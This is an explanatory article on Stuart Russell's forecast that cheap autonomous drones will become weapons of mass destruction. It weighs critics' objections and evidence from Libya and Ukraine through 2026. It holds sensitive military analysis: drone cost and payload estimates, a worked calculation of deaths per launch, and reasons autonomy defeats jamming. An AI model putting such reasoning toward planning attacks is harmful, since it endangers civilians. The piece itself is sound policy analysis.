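# Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lecture and its forecast that autonomous weapons will become weapons of mass destruction

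## What did Russell forecast, and on what grounds?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, a series of radio talks that the BBC has broadcast almost every year since 1948. He was the first computer scientist to do so, according to his own research centre, CHAI (*Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer*, 2021). In the second of his four lectures, Russell warned that cheap drones able to find and kill people on their own would become weapons of mass destruction, and he called for a treaty to ban them.

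Russell spoke at the Whitworth Hall in Manchester on 3 November 2021, and BBC Radio 4 broadcast the recording on 8 December. Those who asked questions afterwards included an air commodore and the head of the AI laboratory at Britain's defence research agency. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott timed the programme and found that Russell spoke for about three quarters of it. Scott complained that the BBC had promised a survey of AI in warfare but broadcast a campaigner's case against one class of weapon. That description of the lecture is fair, but it has no bearing on whether Russell was right.

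The BBC's programme note, quoted in *AI in Warfare* (Day, 2022), described weapons that hunt people without supervision as already available. Russell also told the audience that "you can buy them today", according to Rebecca Gordon's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* in *The Nation*. He laid out the argument at greater length in a 2022 article, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and in June 2023 in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

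### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners call them "killer robots". Russell explains this autonomy in *Issues in Science and Technology* by comparing it to a chess program's. Programmers write the code and press start, but they do not decide the moves, and the game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. A weapon needs no consciousness or malice to be autonomous in the same sense; it only has to pick its target from camera images that the person who launched it never had.

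Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition because a human operator chooses and attacks the target. Russell also leaves out missile defences, which fire on their own but at missiles rather than people. He does not object to military AI as such, and he told the House of Lords committee that submarines and fighter aircraft raise different questions from small weapons aimed at people.

Governments do not all define "autonomous" the same way. Russell told the committee that Britain reserves the word for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent" and calls most of what other countries mean by it "automated". Almost no weapon counts as autonomous under the British definition. Russell's forecast uses the wider definition, close to those of the United Nations and the United States.

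### From components to mass destruction

Russell starts from the premise that autonomous weapons required no new inventions. Such a weapon needs a mobile platform, a way to perceive its surroundings, the ability to make tactical decisions and a means of killing. Gordon reports the same four components from the lecture. Russell writes in *Issues in Science and Technology* that all four existed by 2015. Quadcopters ranged from three centimetres to a metre across. Software for self-driving cars could track people and vehicles in video, and robots could map the inside of a building they had never entered. Programs that played multiplayer video games made roughly the kind of tactical decisions needed, and remotely piloted drones already carried missiles and machine guns.

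Estimates of how long it would take to put the parts together differed. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates spoke of 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell was more specific in a December 2017 interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He thought it would take a few months to build a single quadcopter that could fly into a building, recognise a particular person and hand over a rose, and that a wartime crash programme could develop a miniature, armed, mass-produced version in less than two years.

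Russell next argues that a weapon can be far less reliable than a self-driving car and still be worth launching. He told the House of Lords committee that a car needs "eight 9s" of reliability, or 99.999999 per cent, which allows one failure in a hundred million, while a weapon needs at most one 9, or 90 per cent. In *Issues in Science and Technology* he puts the adequate level for a weapon at 80 per cent and adds that an attacker worried about failure could send three weapons instead of one. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the three works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent.

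The weapons' failures may well not be independent. Russell told the committee that a pattern printed on a tank could make recognition software classify it as an ostrich, and a trick that works on one copy of the software is likely to work on all of them. The low standard also applies only to hitting something, not to sparing bystanders. International humanitarian law obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, so an army that means to obey it needs a far better weapon than a terrorist does. Russell thinks this caution is partly why armed forces have been slow to introduce autonomous weapons.

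Because an autonomous weapon carries nobody and doesn't need a remote operator for each unit, it can also be much smaller and cheaper than a tank, a helicopter or a soldier with a gun. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell describes a scenario he calls speculative, in which a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He suggests that a regular shipping container could hold a million of them. Together they would carry three tonnes of explosive.

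Russell's price estimates for these weapons have varied. Synced (2017) quoted him at $20 to $50 a unit, with one truckload enough to "wipe out a medium-sized city". In 2023 he told the House of Lords committee that he "would imagine" such weapons could cost as little as a landmine, about £6. At these prices, a million units would cost between £6 million and $50 million, less than many individual combat aircraft. Neither figure comes with a costed design, and the lower one is just the price of a landmine.

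Russell's argument centres on scalability, by which he means that the number of weapons in use can grow without a matching growth in the number of people operating them. His clearest statement of it is an essay for the World Economic Forum, Russell (2016), *Robots in war*. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, which requires something like a nation-state, whereas a few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. He told Crowder that once a machine makes the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want," and compared this with the way Google uses a loop in its software to serve a billion customers without a billion employees.

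The same reasoning implies that autonomy is of little use in small numbers. Russell told both Crowder and the House of Lords committee that someone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who are more effective for now, and that only an attacker who wants tens of thousands has to do without them. He therefore expects autonomous weapons to be mass-produced legally for armies and then to reach groups like Islamic State through the arms trade. Rifles spread this way, and he cited the roughly 100 million AK-47s outside government hands as the scale to expect. He does not expect such a group to convert hobby drones in a workshop or to run a secret factory making millions. Because his forecast that the weapons will spread to terrorists depends on states and companies manufacturing them first, he thinks a ban on production could work even though nobody can contain the software.

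The endpoint, in the words of the 2022 article, is "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". The term "weapons of mass destruction" has no single agreed definition, but it traditionally covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Russell classifies weapons by their effect, and writes that a weapon belongs in the category if someone can type a command, press return and kill a million people with it.

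Russell thinks the weapons' selectivity makes the prospect worse. A nuclear bomb kills everyone within range and leaves a radioactive ruin, so even a ruthless government has reasons not to use one. Autonomous weapons could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or the members of one ethnic or religious group, and leave the buildings standing for the attacker. An attacker could also increase the killing gradually, from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without crossing any line comparable to the first use of a nuclear weapon. Autonomous weapons are easier to decide to use because the attacker can choose both whom to kill and how many.

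### From an email to a film

Russell came to the subject in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask him to support a campaign against killer robots. The organisation was worried about errors, such as a robot shooting children who were playing with toy guns. Russell replied by proposing a code of conduct for computer scientists. He later came to regard the emphasis on accidents as a strategic mistake, and his own concern was weapons that work as intended. In an interview with Zeta Alpha, *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he traced this idea partly to the inch-wide, radio-controlled toy quadcopters he had bought for his children in China for about $2.50 each.

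In April 2015 Russell presented the argument in Geneva, at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. He appealed to national self-interest. American scientists had warned President Johnson in the 1960s that biological weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread, and President Nixon later gave them up on the ground that they would make the United States less safe. Russell thought the same reasoning would persuade the great powers again. He recalls in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela received the argument well, but the Americans and the British received it badly.

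In July, Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers at that point; the researchers eventually numbered 4,667, alongside nearly 27,000 other people. The signatories called autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" (Future of Life Institute, 2015, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*). The comparison fits awkwardly with Russell's essay of six months later, which discusses killing power rather than spread and gives the Kalashnikov as the example of a weapon that does *not* scale. By 2023 he had combined the two ideas, telling the House of Lords committee that autonomous weapons could have the lethal effect of a hydrogen bomb and yet proliferate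 like small arms.

Officials kept mistaking Russell's warning for one about Hollywood robots. A senior US defence official told Russell that his experts saw no risk of weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell decided that a film would explain the matter better than more slides, and wrote a one-page outline. He told Crowder that little of it survived. The production company suggested building the film around a sales presentation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, paid for the film.

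In *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of just under eight minutes, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized quadcopter that recognises a face, dodges, and blows a hole in a mannequin's skull. The film then shows unknown perpetrators attacking members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones are entirely computer-generated, though Russell says many of his AI colleagues thought the sales presentation was real. The film premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017, where the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why the meeting was discussing science fiction and said, "Such weapons cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years!"

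### The Kargu-2

Russell answered the ambassador by pointing to the Kargu, a multicopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, which was the lecture's main example. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that can circle before it dives on a target. According to *The Nation*, Russell described a drone "the size of a dinner plate" that carries a kilogram of explosive, and quoted the maker's advertisement: "anti-personnel autonomous hits", with "targets selected on images and face recognition". STM also said that 20 Kargus could work together, according to *The Independent*'s article *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. That would make them a drone swarm in the strict sense, a group of drones that share information and coordinate.

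Accounts differ on when the weapon appeared. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary of the lecture, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a Turkish firm built such a weapon three weeks after the Russians dismissed the idea. According to Russell's 2022 article, the company revealed the Kargu earlier in 2017. Either way, a company was advertising the capability decades before the date the ambassador gave.

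It is harder to establish whether anyone has used it. The claim that the Kargu-2 attacked people in Libya comes from two sentences in a report by a UN panel of experts to the Security Council, United Nations (2021). They concern the offensive that Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, opened against Khalifa Haftar's troops in March 2020. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" attacked Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers, and it named the Kargu-2 as an example of such a system. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

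The word "or" leaves open which weapon struck whom. The remark about connectivity describes the weapons' programming, and the panel did not identify any attack that a Kargu-2 carried out without an operator, or attribute any death to one. The "significant casualties" in the next paragraph are losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel's table of embargo violations gives 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, as the date on which it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya, but this does not establish when the weapon arrived or first flew. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out within months that the panel had not said for certain that anyone died.

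Russell goes further than the panel in *Issues in Science and Technology*, where he writes that the Kargus "autonomously" hunted down retreating fighters. The panel did not use that word to describe the attacks. Its finding is good evidence that Turkey sent Kargus, which the panel believed could attack on their own, to a war zone, but weak evidence that they did so.

Turkey denies even that the Kargu can operate autonomously. STM changed its website to stress that a human stays "in the loop". Russell told the House of Lords committee that at the CCW meeting in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador read out a prepared statement that the Kargu had never been autonomous, that nobody had ever claimed it was, and that saying otherwise slandered the Turkish state. Russell had kept archived copies of the original advertisements. If he quotes them correctly, the denial is wrong about what the company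 claimed, though the advertisements don't prove that the drone performed as described. The Kargu is also much larger than the weapon Russell forecasts. Its charge is more than three hundred times the three grams he has in mind, and a million drones of that size would not fit in a container.

### What kind of forecast this is

In the published accounts of the lecture and in the two later texts, Russell gave no date for his forecast and no number of deaths that would fulfil it. He came closest to a date with "years, not decades" in the open letter and "less than two years" in the 2017 interview, but both phrases refer to when engineers could build the weapon, not when anyone would use it to kill a city's population. The forecast is also conditional on states not banning the technology. In 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even.

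A forecast of this form is hard to refute, since its defenders can always answer that the time has not come. Its parts are easier to check, and they can come true separately:

- Price: a weapon that finds and kills a person unaided sells for tens of dollars, or for as little as a landmine.
- Numbers: a small group launches tens of thousands of weapons at once, with no matching number of operators.
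- Autonomy: weapons in actual use choose their human targets after launch. Final-approach guidance, software that steers a drone to a target a human has already picked, does not meet this test.
- Spread: non-state groups get hold of autonomous weapons through the arms trade, in quantities that begin to resemble those of small arms.
- Mass killing: autonomous weapons kill very large numbers of people in one attack or campaign, possibly chosen by sex, age or ethnicity.

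## Would cheap autonomous drones be weapons of mass destruction?

### What the term covers

Russell's test for a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), a million deaths from one typed command, is stricter than the definition the United Nations adopted in the 1940s. The UN definition covers the four traditional types and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other listed weapons.

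The United States has no single definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). Zachary Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study published by a US Air Force research centre, cites a review that found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Some define WMD by the type of weapon, which excludes drones with ordinary explosives however many people they kill. Others define them by effect, and Kallenborn objects that these would include the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. As he understands American terrorism law, the FBI counts even explosives as WMD. On that reading, a single drone with a bomb would qualify whether or not it could cause mass destruction.

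The definition of WMD has some legal consequences. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may put WMD but don't define the term precisely, so a state that accepted armed drone swarms as WMD would have to keep them out of orbit and off the ocean floor. Neither treaty covers an attack on a city, which is the case that worries Russell.

Kallenborn, a consultant on drones and WMD terrorism, sets the rival definitions aside and asks why governments treat WMD differently from other weapons. He finds that WMD kill many people, cannot spare civilians, and do harm by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drones carry ordinary guns and bombs, so they don't meet the third criterion. But he argues that armed swarms that move and choose targets on their own meet the first two and should count as WMD. Russell was among those who gave him comments on the study.

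Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can always add more drones. His *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020) uses a working threshold of 1,000 drones, each with a hand grenade's worth of explosive, which he admits is arbitrary. By itself, this argument would also apply to a large enough stock of artillery shells. Russell's point about scalability separates the two cases, because autonomous drones, unlike the shells, don't need thousands of people to operate them.

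Kallenborn wrote in 2020 that software could not reliably tell a farmer holding a rake from a soldier holding a rifle, let alone recognise that a soldier was too badly wounded to fight. One drone's mistake could also spread to the rest of the swarm. He compares such weapons to poison gas, which the wind can blow into a town. This argument about civilians is the weaker half of his case because it depends on the state of the technology and on where an army uses it. Kallenborn himself cites a South Korean gun turret that can pick its own targets but stands in the demilitarised zone, where there are hardly any civilians. He also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots may one day distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do, partly because a robot is expendable and so can hold its fire.

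Russell, by contrast, worries that the weapons will be good at choosing their victims. Better recognition software would undermine Kallenborn's argument about civilians and make Russell's scenario more plausible. The two dangers can still exist together. A camera can show someone's sex and approximate age, but whether they are a combatant depends on what they are doing and why. A weapon could pick out every man of fighting age in a city without being able to distinguish the soldiers among them. Kallenborn himself warns that visible ethnic markers could make drone swarms attractive to a government bent on genocide.

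Some of Kallenborn's critics say that only nuclear weapons count as WMD and that drones will never match them. He agrees that no swarm would match the largest hydrogen bombs, but ranks swarms with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, so a weapon can belong to the category without being able to destroy a city. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell said that physical destruction is the wrong measure, because a large swarm could control a city the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and then staying there.

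Under the UN's wording, whether autonomous drones count as a weapon of mass destruction depends on their effect. A very large number that reached their victims would count, while a few dozen of the same drones would not. The label therefore fits an arsenal better than a type of drone, and Russell's forecast depends on whether anyone will build an arsenal that large and whether it would get past the defences.

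### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre doubts both. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* a month after the film came out, he called its story "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. What he disputed were four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

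- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell replied point by point in the same magazine with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In his rejoinder, which CNAS (2018) introduced on its website in February, Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology". Russell has since returned to all four points.

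In the 2021 podcast, Russell recalled hearing in the White House that the United States would never develop or use weapons in this way. He called that naive, even if sincere. His argument requires only that governments buy small anti-personnel drones in bulk for ordinary wars, not that any government wants to massacre people. But he also said he almost wondered why the publicly known technology was not further along.

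One possible reason is that armies have better uses for AI. Scott, who complained that the Reith Lecture was one-sided, had talked to British military cyber specialists and seen "no evidence whatsoever" that they wanted autonomous weapons. He expected Western forces to use AI mainly to run supply lines and make sense of battlefield data, and criticised Russell for leaving these uses out. These uses are significant because support work can occupy most of a force. According to figures Scott reproduces, combat troops made up only 11 per cent of the American force in Iraq in 2005, and most of the rest supported them.

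The omission barely weakens Russell's argument, because he does not object to military AI as such. He writes in his 2022 article that better detection of surprise attacks could be beneficial, and that scientists have some obligation to help those who risk their lives to defend them. A ban on autonomous weapons would still let an army use AI to schedule truck repairs. Scott also described the threat as "currently non-existent". In 2022 there was no threat from millions of lethal drones, but Russell was making a forecast. Scott himself expected adversaries to be less scrupulous than Western forces.

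Scott's doubt about demand is harder to dismiss, and Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, shares it in one of the newest restatements of Russell's case (2026). Choussat argues that states are likely to create a new class of WMD step by step, as they make drones more autonomous to get past each other's defences. Yet he concedes that most countries have no motive to build drones for indiscriminate killing, because an army needs weapons that can tell its own troops from the enemy's. He thinks weaker states may come to want indiscriminate drones as a deterrent. Kallenborn is sceptical of that use because a deterrent has to be reliable, and an enemy with good defences against drones might not believe the threat.

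Scharre regarded the film's claim that people would be helpless against drones as a farce. The US government was already working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He later told Breaking Defense that people will invest more in countermeasures as the threat grows.

Kallenborn's study partly supports him. It cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market and notes that far more defences exist against drones than against nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. How well they would work against a large attack was uncertain. In one modelling exercise that Kallenborn cites, eight drones, half of them off-the-shelf models, attacked an American destroyer and about four got through, although jamming equipment already available would have reduced that number considerably. But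 autonomy does more to defeat jamming than any other defence, because a drone that makes its own decisions has no operator link for a defender to cut.

A city is also much harder to protect than a ship. Chicken wire over a window helps the people indoors, but someone has to put it up beforehand, and people have to go outside eventually. Choussat argues that defences can work well in one place and still leave most of a city uncovered. Scharre is clearly right that defences exist, but it is much less certain that a government would install enough of them across a city before an attack.

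Scharre and Russell agree more about terrorists' access to autonomous weapons than the tone of their exchange suggests. Scharre wrote that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and Russell told Breaking Defense much the same about small numbers of drones. They disagree about large numbers of military-grade drones, which Scharre thinks governments can keep under control.

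Kallenborn raised a related doubt in the podcast, using the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult had about a billion dollars and tried to produce botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was the toxin and climbed out unharmed. Russell replied that groups like this have had to make their own chemical and biological weapons because no company sells them, whereas companies already sell autonomous weapons. This is a good answer for small drones. Kallenborn expected swarms that include larger vehicles to spread much less easily, and Russell said his claim was about large numbers of small devices.

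In his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre pointed to two recent attacks. One group sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted that such attacks would grow larger and more autonomous, and that the drones would eventually cooperate as swarms. He thought it unlikely that non-state groups would reach a scale at which their drones could reasonably be called weapons of mass destruction.

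Kallenborn told Russell in 2021 that he had found none of the counter-arguments in the *IEEE Spectrum* exchange very convincing. But in *Swarming Terror*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) gave reasons to take this one seriously. A terrorist can order 50 drones online but will not have 50 people to fly them, and a pilot's performance drops sharply beyond about four drones at once. Software that lets the drones coordinate would solve this problem, but it is hard to develop. Affordable drones also carry only a few pounds, so a group that wants to kill many people may prefer a truck bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City in 1995.

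These difficulties apply to groups that assemble their own weapons, and Russell doesn't expect mass killing from such groups either. A group that could buy autonomous weapons ready-made wouldn't need the pilots or the programmers. Scharre's doubts about terrorists therefore depend largely on his doubt about mass production. If no state or company mass-produces the weapons, he is probably right about terrorists too.

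### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation shows how much depends on production and defence. The inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration and do not predict any real attack:

deaths = number launched × share that get through × share of those that kill

Suppose that 80 per cent of the drones that get through kill one person each, and that no two target the same person. Russell considers 80 per cent reliability adequate for a weapon.

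| Drones launched | All get through | 10% get through | 1% get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 deaths | 80,000 deaths | 8,000 deaths |
| 10,000 | 8,000 deaths | 800 deaths | 80 deaths |

Russell has assumed modest success rates. The blog TYWKIWDBI (2017) quotes him as saying that "only 5 or 10%" of the weapons would have to find their target. At those rates, a million drones would kill between 40,000 and 80,000 people, close to the range of 39,000 to 80,000 that Kallenborn's study gives for the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. An attack on that scale would be mass destruction by any definition based on effect, even though the defenders would have stopped at least nine drones in ten. But 10,000 drones facing a defence that stops 99 per cent of them would kill 80 people, less than half the 168 who died in the Oklahoma City bombing.

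Using 10,000 drones instead of a million cuts the deaths by a factor of a hundred, and so does a defence that lets through one drone in a hundred. Better AI makes much less difference to the last term in the formula, the share of drones that kill someone after getting through. Raising that share from 80 to 90 per cent would increase the number of deaths by only an eighth. AI matters more in the other two terms, because it lets a few people launch a million drones and makes the drones harder to jam. But this software is of little use to a mass murderer until somebody has manufactured the drones.

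## What have drones done in war since 2021?

Ukraine now makes millions of small attack drones, but human operators still choose the targets for most of them. The war there has tested Russell's claims about price and production more fully than his claims about autonomy.

### Price, numbers and size

In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and planned to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most appear to be first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put FPV production for 2026 at 8 to 9 million. These are Ukrainian claims, and Zelensky was seeking money to double output, but the government's purchases have also grown quickly. Powers's *Ukraine's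 drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reported that by 11 October the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline mistakes deliveries for production and overstates the increase, which was almost 270 per cent.

Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, or a million in a little over five weeks. A government at war can therefore build small armed drones in the quantity Russell imagined. But Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce *tiny* drones for use as weapons of mass destruction, and Ukraine's production doesn't show whether they will.

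The drones cost more than Russell expected. A $400 FPV drone destroyed a $19 million Russian attack helicopter, according to *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). The drone's price was eight times the top of the range Russell gave in 2017 and about fifty times the price of his landmine. A million such drones would cost $400 million, about the price of 21 of those helicopters, which a state can afford but few terrorist groups could.

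Autonomy makes a drone more expensive. The Nvidia computer that Ukrainian investigators found in a Russian drone this summer sells for a few thousand Norwegian kroner (several hundred dollars), according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which carried a news agency's account of a *New York Times* investigation. The computer alone may therefore cost as much as a basic FPV drone. Purpose-built loitering munitions are far more expensive. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* (April 2024) put the price of one that can carry a few kilograms of explosive up to 50 kilometres at about $50,000.

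The weapons in these reports are also much larger than the palm-sized quadcopter in *Slaughterbots*. They include small winged drones, loitering munitions the size of a model aircraft, and quadcopters that drop hand grenades. They are probably larger because armies have to destroy vehicles, guns and shelters as well as kill people, and three grams of explosive would do little damage to a truck. These weapons, like the Kargu, are far too large for a million to fit in Russell's container.

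### Who chooses the target

In June 2023 Russell thought that piloted drones were doing the damage in Ukraine. He told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that soldiers were using them to drop grenades into trenches and direct artillery fire, and that this was probably raising casualties among troops. He said autonomous weapons had arrived more slowly than most AI researchers expected. He attributed the delay to legal caution and a shortage of talent, because the best AI researchers refused to work on such weapons and civilian companies paid far better. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, which went from poorly understood physics to a usable bomb in about two years.

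A few months earlier, CITRIS, a University of California research institute, had reported on a poll Russell conducted with colleagues, who agreed that a graduate student could produce the software for autonomous weapons in a single term. If they were right, something other than basic engineering was holding armies back. One likely reason is that human pilots were doing the job well enough.

Jamming has made pilots less useful, because an FPV drone depends on a radio link that a jammer near the target can cut during the final approach. Guidance software can keep the drone on course after the link fails. In October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* reported that the use of AI-guided drones was growing and that jamming might be losing its effect.

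Russell had argued that autonomy is of little use in small numbers. But jamming makes it useful even in a single drone, because an autonomous drone can finish its attack without its pilot. Armies can therefore adopt autonomy gradually, long before anyone tries to launch ten thousand drones together.

The same software can gradually take over the choice of target. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report, quotes a Ukrainian soldier who says that the pilot may not see a target that the AI has spotted from a kilometre away. If the pilot approves the target, the drone is still remotely piloted under the definition used here, though the pilot is relying on the software to know what is there. If nobody has to approve it, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The difference may be a single software setting that an observer on the ground could not see.

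By April 2024 Russell had told *Scientific American* that it was "pretty well accepted" that the Ukrainians had "already moved to fully autonomous weapons" because jamming was so effective. The article also quoted a Ukrainian commander, Yaroslav Honchar, who said that the country already conducted fully robotic operations. Later reports describe two experiments, one on each side, but do not support the claim of a general move to full autonomy.

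The Ukrainian experiment took place near Bakhmut. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* at a London event in June 2026 that it had happened about two years earlier. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, the team sent pre-programmed quadcopters to an area near the front, where a "Terminator mode" switched on. Tyson's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) puts the number of drones at ten. The operators lost contact once the drones arrived, and the software then searched for targets and decided what to attack (Сизов, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, 2026). The developers said destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers lay in the area afterwards.

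If this account is accurate, autonomous weapons have chosen and killed human beings. But it rests solely on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. He claims first-hand knowledge of the test, though his present company took no part in it. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) therefore treated the story as an arms maker's claim. In Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyy says that it was a test and that the Ukrainians never put the system into wider use. This makes him more believable, since a drone seller would gain more by saying that the army had adopted it.

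The evidence for the Russian experiment is better. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged drone, killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), its operators had directed it towards a specific place, where Ukrainian investigators believe AI was to choose the final target. Tu.no reports that the drone was heading for a petrol station but hit a wall, and that the wreckage killed them.

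The investigators examined the remains of this drone and others. Some had come down without exploding, and their data was not encrypted, so the investigators could look at pictures taken in flight and work out from the code which targets the drones were trained to recognise, including propane tanks. In 2024 Kallenborn had told *Scientific American* that people would learn what such weapons could do by capturing them and reading their code. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its hardware but said the chips have many uses. Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the chips the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. The code is stronger evidence than the chips because it shows what the computer was for. However, the investigators work for one side in the war, and the readable data may have come from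 other drones of the same kind.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because, after launch, it was meant to find and attack an object that no human had picked out. But it was looking for a fuel tank at a place its operators had chosen, and it killed the three people by accident. Russell's forecast concerns machines that pick out people to kill. Of the two cases, only the Bakhmut test is an example of that, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

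How often such weapons hit their targets is unknown because armies do not release the data, as *Scientific American* noted. Kokhanovskyy's boast that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" does not establish a hit rate. A senior British officer told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2023 only that the armed forces were comparing autonomous with non-autonomous systems. Russell's estimate that 80 or 90 per cent reliability is enough for a weapon therefore remains untested.

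In these accounts, drone swarms are still being developed. Powers reports that Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop them. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut attacked in the same area, but the published accounts don't indicate that they coordinated. The recognition software will probably improve sooner, because developers have so much material to train it on. Сизов reports that the American start-up Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI.

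### Casualties

Piloted drones have changed how soldiers fight. РБК-Україна credits the large number of FPV drones with ending the Russian practice of assaulting in groups of 30 to 50. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that by February 2026 machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line. Russell told the House of Lords committee in 2023 that trenches were becoming less viable as protection and that he had read of soldiers needing to go underground.

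The figures for civilians are more precise. In October 2026 short-range drones killed 68 civilians in Ukraine and injured 380, which was 19 per cent of the month's civilian casualties, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). In September they caused 562 civilian casualties, or 23 per cent of the total, according to UN figures in EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). A temporary local ceasefire in the Kherson region may explain part of the fall.

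| Weapon, October 2026 | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |

Drones of all kinds caused more than 19 per cent of the casualties, but the figures don't show how much more, because the UN counts long-range drones together with missiles. The figures also leave out soldiers. Glide bombs, which aircraft release at a distance, killed 22 per cent of the civilians they hit, compared with 15 per cent for short-range drones.

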